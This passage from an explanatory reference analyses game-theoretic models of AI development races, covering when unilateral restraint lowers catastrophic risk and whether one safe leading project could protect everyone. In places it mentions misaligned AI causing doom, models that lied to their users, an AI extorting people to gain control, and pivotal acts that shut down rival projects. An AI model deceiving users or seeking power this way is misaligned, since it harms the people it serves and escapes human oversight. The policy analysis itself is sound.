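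This model suits work that goes into a common pool, such as published safety research or shared monitoring. It is less suited to the risk that each project creates. If A's project has a 5% risk and B's has 20%, A can't bring the sum below 20% however careful it is, so B has to reduce its own risk. The one-for-one cutback also depends on extra safety being worth less when the world is already fairly safe. If risks simply add up and every catastrophe does the same harm, removing one percentage point is worth as much at a total risk of 5% as at 30%, so a project has no reason to relax when its rival becomes more careful.

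### When harm builds up to a threshold

In the cases so far, any restraint reduces the risk by some amount. But harms may instead accumulate without disaster until their total crosses a tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give examples including antibiotic use, which can eventually make a disease resistant, and space debris, which can make an orbit unusable. Polborn's threshold, by contrast, depends on the single most reckless project. Whether AI harms accumulate in this way is an empirical question.

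If everyone knows where the threshold is, the parties may cooperate more easily than under plain summation. If the others have done just enough that your share will decide the outcome, skimping would bring on the catastrophe, so you do your part. In Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a treaty can therefore work without any further penalty, as long as avoiding the threshold is worth much more than it costs.

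Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played once in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contribution, but neither was binding.

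The threshold was 150 chips for some groups, while for others a spinning wheel on a computer set it between 100 and 200 after they had bought their chips. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth can save €5 by leaving out the five expensive chips, but will then lose €15. When the threshold is unknown, each chip the group buys between the 100th and the 200th lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the 5 cents that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs €1. The whole group gains €2 from the same chip, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

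The students behaved much as this predicts. With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the two failures one player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. With an unknown threshold, none of the 20 groups avoided it. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

Half of the groups in each set faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20 instead of a fixed €15, which made no significant difference. The players could cooperate without knowing how large the loss would be, as long as they knew the threshold for disaster.

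Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average compared with 150, and then bought fewer than 80. Around four in five players in these groups bought less than they had pledged, while 98% of players who knew the threshold bought at least as much as they had pledged. Ambitious targets may therefore be a poor guide to what the parties will do.

A little uncertainty about the threshold is enough to cause this failure. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range in which the threshold could lie. Eight of ten groups succeeded when the threshold was exactly 150, four of ten when it lay between 145 and 155, and none when it lay between 140 and 160 or in a wider range.

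People may do slightly better if they learn more about the threshold as they play. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play over ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups at first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then unexpectedly got a narrower range halfway through. A range of $108 to $132 revived cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably so, while a range of $84 to $156 did not. If AI projects faced a threshold like this, tests that showed only roughly how close they were to it might not be enough to make them cooperate.

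As in the effort game, no player gained from another's loss, so the failures are probably a better guide to a race than the successes.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens cooperation, but it can make one party's restraint more useful. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nobody else buys any chips, a player who buys 15 gets only the small payment per chip and does nothing to prevent disaster. If the threshold is unknown and the total is already above 100, each extra chip makes disaster less likely, whatever the others do afterwards.

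### Would a rival take up the slack?

The main objection to unilateral restraint under the summation rule is that a rival will respond by taking more risk. It might hire the engineers and win the customers that the restrained project gives up. Restraint doesn't make the world safer if the rival adds at least as much risk as the project removed.

If the risks add up, a project that removes a risk of *p* still makes the world safer as long as the rival adds less than *p*. If failures are independent, the limit is *p*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the rival's risk before it responds. The same factor, 1 − *q*, reduced the value of screening, because removing a risk does less good when the rival is dangerous.

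| Own risk | Rival's risk | World risk if both continue | World risk if the project stops and the rival doesn't react | Rival's risk at which stopping achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 30% | 31.4% | 30% | 31.4% |
| 30% | 2% | 31.4% | 2% | 31.4% |

If one of two equally dangerous projects stops, the other would have to become nearly twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If a very safe project stops and its rival is dangerous, the rival's risk has to rise only from 30% to 31.4%. If the dangerous project stops instead, the safe one would have to become almost sixteen times as dangerous. The objection is therefore most plausible for the safest companies. It is also somewhat stronger when there are many rivals, since nine of them can cancel a nine-point reduction in risk by adding about one point each.

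A project that slows down instead of stopping removes less risk, so a smaller increase in its rival's risk cancels the benefit. Suppose both projects start at 10% and one halves its risk. The benefit disappears if the rival's risk rises to 14.7%.

The models make different predictions about how a rival would respond when another project becomes safer. In Varian's, the party that was doing all the work cuts its effort by exactly as much as the other adds, so overall safety stays the same. In Kunreuther and Heal's, the rival has more reason to be careful, because its own safety is worth more when the other project is safer. If a project with a 10% risk stops, the value of safety to its rival rises by a ninth. Neither model includes a rival that speeds up because it sees a chance to win.

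The danger may also shift without the rival doing anything. Heal and Kunreuther note that terrorists prefer the airlines with the weakest security, so when one airline improves, the others become likelier targets. Similarly, criminals who can't get help from one company's AI may turn to another's. Some of the risk then moves elsewhere instead of disappearing, although the remaining targets also have a stronger reason to protect themselves.

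People who argue that restraint is futile sometimes say both that the rival is already going as fast as it can and that it will go faster if others slow down. These claims can both be true only if the others' restraint gives the rival something it lacked, such as staff, computer chips or money. People making this argument need to identify that resource and show that the rival's use of it would add enough danger to offset what the restraint removes.

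Even a response too small to cancel the benefit can be enough to stop a project from holding back. If the rival adds a risk of *a*, restraint is worth its cost to the project only if

(*p*(1 − *q*) − *a*) × *L* > *c*

With both risks at 10% and *L* at 1,000, restraint is worth 90 to a project if its rival doesn't react. If the project gives up 60 by holding back, it should do so. But if the rival's risk rises by four points in response, the benefit falls to 50 and the project will race, even though its restraint would still have cut the risk to the world from 19% to 14%.

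## When only the first system matters

Under the first-system rule, a reckless project does harm only if it wins. If it finishes second, the winner's system has already either caused a catastrophe or become strong enough to keep later systems from causing one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used this rule in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and several later models of AI races build on their model. Polborn describes them as assuming that all other groups cease operation once one group succeeds.

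### Safety as a handicap

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Restraint here means building more carefully and therefore more slowly.

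A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at zero enmity it doesn't mind who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten an economy they all care about.

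Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is full, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the other team could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.2, and would do so, because a small chance of winning safely is better than none. The risk would then be slightly over 80%. The leader's extra care raises the risk because it lets the other team win, which that team can do only by taking much less care.

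If *e* were 0.5, the second team would benefit somewhat from the leader's safe victory, and the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6 before the second team wanted to overtake. In general, the leader can raise its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1.

Restraint by the second team has the opposite effect. If it withdrew, the leader could take every precaution, and the risk would fall from 70% to zero, even though the second team was never going to win. A project's chance of finishing first can be a poor guide to how much danger it adds, because a close second forces the winner to hurry. If a third team were right behind the second, though, the second team's withdrawal would reduce the risk very little.

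Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, extra information can each make a disaster more likely. The table shows the risk implied by their model if each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 42% |
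| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 67% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% |

When no team knows even its own capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut harms the world only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five. The expected harm to each team from its own carelessness therefore falls as the number of teams grows. When everyone knows every team's capability, having more teams is more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The leader's average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

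The effect of information depends on the assumption that the slightest edge wins for certain. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck play a part. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners to get ahead if they are nearly level. Emery and colleagues conclude that the second effect dominates only when small leads are very decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy. Inspections may therefore calm a race if they show that a rival is holding back, but may speed it up if they show that the rival is almost level.

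### Why more firms make this race more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors bring more danger. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. The model fits the first-system rule because the firms compete to reach AGI first and the risk is conditional on one of them reaching it.

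Polborn's earlier weakest-link model gave the opposite result, with the safest equilibrium usually becoming safer as players joined. The results differ because a firm that goes beyond the others' limits adds the same danger under the weakest-link rule however many rivals it has, whereas under the first-system rule its extra carelessness matters only if it wins.

Suppose each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. With nine equal rivals instead of one, a firm gains almost two thirds less from speeding up slightly, the same drop as in Polborn's earlier model. But the chance that its own carelessness decides the outcome falls from a half to a tenth, a drop of four fifths. So as the number of rivals grows, the downside of recklessness for the firm shrinks faster than the benefit.

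A toy version made for this reference, much simpler than the published model, gives a rough idea of the size of the risk. Each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it wins, its system causes doom with probability *x*. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and doom is worth −1 to every firm. Delay carries no penalty. With *n* identical firms, the equilibrium value of *x* is (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1), which is also the probability of doom.

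| Firms | Risk of doom | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With more than three firms, every firm expects to lose from the race but stays in it. If one of four firms left, the other three would still run a 25% risk of doom, so the firm that left would expect to lose 0.25, compared with 0.09 if it stayed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms in their own model, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for the firms but they still race. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

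Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom also depends on the critical number. Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer firms than this, because each firm can increase safety as well as speed, and raise it when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a cautious public project, even though adding ordinary competitors makes the race more dangerous.

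A firm in this kind of race can benefit from slowing down on its own if its rivals believe its commitment. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to a safer pace, and all of them can end up better off. The toy version with two firms gives the same result. If one firm commits to putting only 10% of its resources into speed, its rival's best response is to cut its own share from 20% to 15.5%, because the rival is now more likely to win and so its own carelessness matters more. The risk to the world falls from 20% to 13.3%. The committed firm's chance of finishing first drops from 50% to 39%, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, while the rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.38.

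The careful leader in *Racing to the precipice* made things worse because falling even slightly behind meant losing the race to a more reckless team. Here, a slower firm loses only part of its chance of winning. Whether a safety-minded company helps or harms by slowing down therefore depends partly on how much a small lead improves the odds of winning.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last stage of a race, when two players could each deploy an AGI and have to decide whether to go first. Restraint means waiting. The AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

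leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, whatever the size of *D*. Suppose *V* is 50, *I* is 10 and π is 80%. If each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, leading is worth −10 and following −40. If each loses 1,000, leading is worth −170 and following −200. Leading is better by 30 in both cases.

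A player may therefore deploy even when it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region". With *D* at 200, the region runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 62.5, where a player no longer expects to lose by deploying. With *D* at 1,000, it still starts at 12.5 but extends to 262.5. A larger catastrophe thus widens the region without discouraging anyone from going first.

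This conclusion follows only if the rival is going to deploy. The player compares leading with following, and somebody deploys an AGI in both cases. Tan openly treats the opponent's acceleration as the default in a race already under way, and he argues that a player who waits does not affect the likelihood of catastrophe. But in his model π rises with the time spent on safety research, so the risk would fall if both players waited. Waiting leaves the risk unchanged only if the rival deploys an equally safe system just as early. The marginal risk is then zero by assumption, because one project has replaced an identical one.

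Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, he assumes that a country that waits survives, with a payoff of roughly 0. The value of a first strike then has to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, so a more destructive war deters more strongly. The same formula gives the upper end of the suicide region. Danger doesn't deter in the AI case because Tan assumes that waiting can't keep the peace the way it can in a nuclear standoff.

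Although the size of the catastrophe cancels out, a higher probability of catastrophe still deters a project from leading, even when its rival is certain to deploy, because the winner collects its prize only if its system is safe. With *V* at 50 and *I* at 10, following becomes better than leading once the risk is above 80%.

The size of the catastrophe also matters again if the players differ in safety. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With *D* at 200, it would rather deploy a worthless AGI, at an expected loss of 50, than let the rival deploy, at an expected loss of 60. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference in safety, so a larger catastrophe makes the player keener to go first. Both players can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. If a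 player thought its rival was safer, a larger catastrophe would make it less keen to go first.

### When greater danger makes restraint stable

Tan's two payoffs don't cover the case in which neither player deploys. The following extension, which is this reference's own, sets the payoff in that case to 0 and gives each player an even chance of being the leader if both try to deploy. *V*, *I* and π are as before.

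| Cost of catastrophe (*D*) | Deploy while rival waits | Both deploy | Wait while rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | −10 | Both are better off deploying |
| 100 | 10 | −5 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 200 | −10 | −25 | −40 | Stag hunt |
| 1,000 | −170 | −185 | −200 | Stag hunt |

The stag hunt begins when *D* reaches 150, and so does the suicide region for an AGI worth 50. Both describe a situation in which deploying alone is worse than nobody deploying, but following is worse than leading. Tan concludes that the players will race. In a stag hunt, however, mutual waiting is also stable, and it requires less trust as the danger grows. When *D* is 200, a player should wait if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will wait. When *D* is 1,000, 8% is enough. Neither side would therefore want to break an agreement to wait under the conditions in which Tan expects a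 ruinous race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, draws the hopeful conclusion from very similar payoffs. Its author, who teaches philosophy, considers two sides that each decide whether to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). Restraint means not building it. Write *q* for the probability that the winner's ASI is misaligned and causes doom. A safe victory is worth *W*, losing to a safe rival is worth *L*, and doom costs |*D*|. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. The other expected payoffs are

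build alone: (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|

both build: (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 − *q*|*D*|

hold back while the rival builds: (1 − *q*)*L* − *q*|*D*|

As in the RAND model, joining a race always pays, provided that winning is better than losing and doom is not certain. Starting a race pays only if

*q* < *W*/(*W* + |*D*|)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The game is normally a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. This threshold is Tan's condition for deployment to be worthwhile in itself, with the cost of deployment set to zero.

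*L* does not appear in the threshold, so however terrible losing would be, in this model it gives a side a reason to build only if the rival is going to build. People who defend racing often cite the horror of a rival's victory, but that does not justify starting a race.

The threshold depends on how much the people in charge value winning, which may differ from how much a government or an ethicist would. One reader of the post pointed out that building ASI quickly could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If a leader thinks winning is as good as doom is bad, starting a race is worth the risk to them up to a *q* of 50%.

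Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues, who found that enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, consider countries that can still decide whether to race, while Tan's players are already racing. But a pause can be stable even after a race has begun. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model has an equilibrium in which two equally advanced firms pause if they are not too far above the safe level and race if they are further above it. At that distance, safety research would need a long time to catch up, and each further advance adds no more danger than the one before and possibly less.

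The firms in that game may pause, but racing at full speed can also be an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Faster safety research alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the firms will wait for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on a game of the same kind, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, but hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a safe pace.

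The same distinction affects how much a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", might change what the rivals do. Tan expects little change, because a higher estimate of *D* cancels out like any other, and a player that believes it is safer than its rivals might even speed up. But if the rivals could still coordinate, a warning that raised *D* from 100 to 200 would turn the prisoner's dilemma in the table into a stag hunt. They might also conclude that π was lower than they had thought, which would make going first less attractive even in Tan's comparison.

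Tan proposes changing the payoffs for players who are sure that their rival will deploy. One way is to make a developer deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, a liability of 2*D* is enough to prevent any deployment that would leave the two players worse off in total. If *D* is 200, the liability is 400, but the developer pays it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified developer always forfeited its deposit, as Tan proposes elsewhere in the paper, a deposit of 80 would have the same effect. For a global catastrophe, either sum would probably be more than anyone could pay. Tan acknowledges this about the full 2*D*, but argues that a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for deployment.

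The other way is to share the prize. If the follower received 44% of the AGI's value in the same example, the leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players combined. With *D* at 1,000, the share would have to be 49%. At an equal split, a player would gain nothing by going first and would still bear the cost of deployment. Prize-sharing would also help with a weakness that Tan sees in verification. Inspectors can reassure a leader that its rival is years away, but a follower that learns the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. It has less reason to do so if it will receive a large share anyway.

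### If the loser's system is still dangerous

Joining a race seems to have no downside in these models because the loser's system can't cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explicitly assumes that the first ASI can defeat or prevent any later one, so if the first is aligned, every later one will be too. In a comment under the post, its author notes that the game can change if a loser's misaligned AI can still cause doom. At high values of *q*, each side would then hold back whatever the other did.

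The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Let λ be the probability that the loser's system causes doom if it is misaligned and the winner's system is sound. Assume that each system is misaligned with probability *q*, independently of the other. When both sides build, the probability of doom rises from *q* to

*q* + (1 − *q*)λ*q*

Suppose also that losing is as bad as winning is good, so *W* = |*L*|. A side that joins the race turns a certain loss into an even chance of winning. If the rival's system is sound, this is worth *W* on average, but it also adds a λ*q* chance of doom. Joining therefore pays only if

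*q* < *W*/(λ|*D*|)

The condition for starting a race stays the same, because a side that builds alone has no loser's system to worry about. With *W* at 1 and |*D*| at 9, the games are:

| λ | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *q* below 10% | *q* above 10% | Never |
| 0.1 | *q* below 10% | *q* above 10% | Never |
| 0.5 | *q* below 10% | *q* from 10% to 22% | *q* above 22% |
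| 1 | *q* below 10% | *q* from 10% to 11% | *q* above 11% |

At λ = 0, only the first system matters. At λ = 1, any misaligned system is enough to cause doom, and the stag hunt almost disappears. A side that thinks the risk is 30% should then hold back even if its rival is certain to race. At λ = 0.1, no level of risk justifies holding back against a rival that is certain to race, so the same side should join the race. Two sides could agree on everything else in the model, including the 30% risk, and still make opposite choices because they disagree about λ.

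The limit also depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing to a safe rival is as bad as doom, joining is worthwhile at any risk short of certainty, even when λ is 1, because a side that holds back can expect the worst outcome anyway. If losing is worth 0, the limit falls to about 5% when λ is 1 and 11% when it is 0.5. *L* had no effect on whether to start a race, but it has a large effect on whether to join one once the loser's system can do harm.

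Assuming that failures are independent is probably too pessimistic if both sides use the same methods. The limit for joining depends on the chance that the loser's system is misaligned when the winner's is not. If that chance is only a quarter of *q*, the limit is four times as high, or 44% instead of 11% when λ is 1.

Emery and colleagues relax the same assumption and seem to reach the opposite result. In their model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the losers' safety. For plausible weights, the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' weight increases, because losers are often the less capable teams, which cut more corners, and because every team is tempted to rely on the safety work of others. More weight on the losers also means less on the winner, so a team that expects to win has less reason to be careful. But their players always race and choose only how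 careful to be, whereas in the λ model the loser's danger is added to the winner's, and a side can avoid adding it by staying out. Dangerous losers can therefore make a race worse for those in it while giving each side a stronger reason not to join.

λ depends on what a safe winner could do about a dangerous system that somebody else finishes later. If the winner could find and shut down that system, λ would be close to zero. If the later system could release an engineered virus before anyone noticed, λ could be high even though the winner's own system worked as intended.

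## When one safe project can protect everyone

The main argument against a careful leader slowing down depends on λ being low. A leader that holds back removes the risk from its own project, but it may also remove the only system that could protect the world from a more careless rival. Anthropic uses a version of this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it expects that if a more careful developer pauses, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

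Defenders of this argument accept that the leader might cause a catastrophe itself, but they think that leaving someone less careful to build a powerful system can be more dangerous than building one too hastily. They want the careful projects, taken together, to stay strong enough to contain the careless ones, which doesn't necessarily mean going as fast as they can.

### What a safe system could do for everyone else

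A safe system could find and fix security holes before a dangerous one exploited them, and watch for signs of dangerous systems at work. If safe systems already did much of the economy's work, a dangerous system would find it harder to make money or gain allies. The leading project could also help governments detect and stop dangerous projects, or share its safety methods with its rivals.

In an online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought analysis of merging the Western AGI projects, one reader compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and the reader doubted that an aligned system would help much if it was drawn three months before a misaligned one. One of the two authors replied that it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch".

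This author thought a single responsible company could help by milder means than disabling its rivals. It could share an alignment method that works for more powerful systems, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, or show that a company can be careful and still make money. The reader thought the method would have about a 75% chance of making a meaningful difference to the risk, the evidence about 30%, and the commercial example about 20%, but doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to their competitors.

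This kind of protection works only if rivals change their behavior. One prediction was that customers would prefer an AI that would not turn against them, which would put pressure on careless companies. One reader later became more doubtful of this, because several companies had released models that lied to their users, and many people, including that reader, had switched to those models for their greater capability.

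### Four conditions

A leading project that wants to protect the world without its rivals' cooperation needs more than a safe system. It must have its defences in place before a rival's dangerous system can cause a catastrophe, and it must be able to defend every important target or stop every dangerous project. Governments and the owners of whatever it defends must also let it act.

Let *s* be the probability that the leader's system is safe, and *m* the probability that a leader with a safe system also meets the other three conditions, so that *m* equals 1 − λ. Suppose that a rival's system would cause a catastrophe with probability *r* if nobody stopped it, independently of whether the leader's system is safe. If the leader stops, the risk to the world is *r*. If the leader continues, the risk is

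(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *m*)*r*

The first term is the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe. The rest is the chance that the leader's system is safe but fails to stop the rival from causing one.

In the table, the leader's own risk is 10% and the rival's is 20%, so the world's risk is 20% if the leader stops.

| Chance of meeting each of the other three conditions | Chance that a safe leader can protect everyone (*m*) | World risk if the leader continues |
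|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 73% | 14.9% |
| 80% | 51% | 18.8% |
| 70% | 34% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 22% | 24.1% |

A leader that is sure it can protect everyone halves the risk by continuing. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, continuing barely reduces the risk. At 70%, the world would be safer if the leader stopped, even though the leader is only half as dangerous as its rival.

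In general, continuing lowers the risk if

*m* > (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) / (*sr*)

Against a rival with a 20% risk, a leader with a 1% risk needs only a 4% chance of being able to protect everyone. At a 5% risk it needs a 21% chance, and at a 10% risk it needs 44%. A leader as dangerous as its rival would need a 100% chance. The argument is much stronger if the rival is very dangerous: against a rival with a 50% risk, a leader with a 10% risk needs only an 11% chance.

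These results deserve some caution, because multiplying the probabilities of several conditions can make almost any plan look hopeless. The conditions may be related, since a government that trusts the leader might also give it more time. A leader that can't stop its rivals may still persuade them to adopt its methods. However, the calculation also assumes that nobody would replace the leader. If an equally careful project were close behind, the world might lose very little protection if the leader withdrew.

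### Spending a lead

Most of the argument concerns a leader that stops, but a leader that slows down may still finish in time. If it is a year ahead and needs four months to put its defences in place, it can spend the other eight on safety and still protect everyone. The argument therefore gives the leader a reason to keep enough of a lead, rather than to go as fast as possible.

In practice, the size of a lead is uncertain, so extra care usually lowers the leader's chance of arriving in time. Suppose care raises the leader's chance of having a safe system from 90% to 95% but lowers its chance of arriving in time from 90% to 70%, while the other two conditions stay at 80% each. If the rival's risk is 20%, the extra care reduces the world's risk from 17.6% to 15.5%. If the rival's risk is 50%, the same care increases the world's risk from 29.1% to 31.2%. Two companies in identical positions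 could therefore disagree about slowing down only because they disagree about how risky their rival is.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that a country can race now to slow down later, because a larger lead gives it more time to pause when pausing matters most. But they add that if the United States builds its lead partly to beat China, American politicians may find it harder to give up any of that lead by pausing.

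The conditions are also in tension with each other. A pivotal act is a single, large act that puts the world on a safer course, such as using an advanced AI to shut down every other project. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an online essay, endorses a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody in his community has named a suitable weak pivotal act. Such an act would require an AGI weak enough to be safe without special effort, but the act would still have to be powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.

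Suppose a leader could build a modest system with a 1% risk of catastrophe or a powerful one with a 20% risk. If it causes no catastrophe, the modest system has a 5% chance of protecting everyone, and the powerful one has a 60% chance. If the rival's risk is 20%, the modest system lowers the world's risk slightly, to 19.8%, while the powerful one raises it to 26.4%. If the rival's risk is 50%, the modest system lowers the world's risk to 48%, and the powerful one lowers it to 36%. So the leaders who most fear their rival will be the most willing to build the powerful system.

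### An attacker needs only one opening

The third condition, being able to defend every target, may be the hardest to meet. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse a conflict in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker has to break through only one. They find that with many fronts the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each front, and that it sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

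A simple contest shows how this can happen, though its details may differ from those of Clark and Konrad's model. Each side chooses how much effort to put into each front. If the defender's effort on a front is *d* and the attacker's is *a*, the defender holds it with probability 9*d*/(9*d* + *a*), which is 90% when their efforts are equal. The defender gains 100 by holding every front, and the attacker gains 100 by breaking through on at least one. The table shows the equilibrium.

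| Fronts | Chance that the defender makes any effort | Chance that every front holds | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 81 |
| 5 | 100% | 59% | 30 |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 0 |
| 19 | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| 100 | 9% | 3% | 0 |

With ten fronts, the defender's expected gain only equals the effort it puts in, so its payoff is zero. With more than ten, defending every front all the time would take more effort than it was worth, so the defender often gives up at the start. The limit is higher for a defender that cares more about the outcome. If success were worth ten times as much to the defender as to the attacker, the defender's payoff would reach zero at 91 fronts instead of ten.

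A safe AI project could be in the same position. It might be stronger than any attacker in every encounter and still fail to protect the world, because an attacker can try attacking the power grid, the water supply, a biological laboratory and anything else it can reach. Here the weakest-link rule applies to targets instead of projects.

A protector has less to cover if it stops dangerous projects before they finish, because far fewer projects can build frontier AI than there are targets to defend. Even fewer factories make the most advanced chips. This is a practical reason to go beyond defence and shut rivals down, which is a much more aggressive plan. But the protector has to stop every dangerous project, and the number of them will grow if the technology becomes cheaper.

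Thieves could also copy the protector's own system and remove its safeguards, which would put it in the hands of a careless rival. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis gives an example of how this risk changes with the number of projects. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a system from one central project. Against three projects with different security, they have to divide their effort, so their chance against each falls to 33%, but their chance of at least one theft rises to 70%. Having several careful projects gives the world more chances of a safe system, but also gives thieves more chances to steal one.

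### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Whether one safe project can protect everyone depends partly on whether advanced AI helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may differ for different kinds of attack.

Software gives the leading project some advantages. Its system can search for flaws before anyone else has a system that can find them, and a single repair may protect a million computers running the same program if they all install it. But some owners install repairs late or never, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A few months' lead helps much less if hospitals and power companies take a year to update their machines.

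Biological defence is slower. An AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it around the world while the disease spread. Air filters and protective masks work against many diseases and can be ready before an emergency, but someone has to pay for them in advance. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, but this is a weakest-link problem, since an attacker may need only one supplier that doesn't check. A leading project could therefore stop attacks on computers but still fail to stop an engineered virus.

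The reader with the urn thinks attackers generally have the advantage when it comes to the worst outcomes. If two sides had similar resources and one tried to destroy humanity while the other tried to protect it, the reader expects the destroyers to win, because people die easily and an attacker could threaten them or their families. The reader concedes that killing everyone with today's technology would be hard, but thinks an AI that wanted control might need to extort only a small number of people.

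The author who defended the good apple thought one safe project could do more good than one unsafe project did harm, "by a large margin", at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years. The author also thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the aggregation rule changes during the race. A company could do most of its good early, by sharing methods and evidence, and might not need the most powerful system to do it. A company that says it has to stay ahead all the way to superhuman AI is counting on protecting people when protection is least likely to work.

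Protection also has to last. A defence with a 95% chance of holding each year has about a 60% chance of holding for ten years. Rivals keep improving, and the methods that kept one generation of the leader's systems safe may not work on the next, so the leader has to meet all four conditions again with each new system.

### Too many protectors and too little safety

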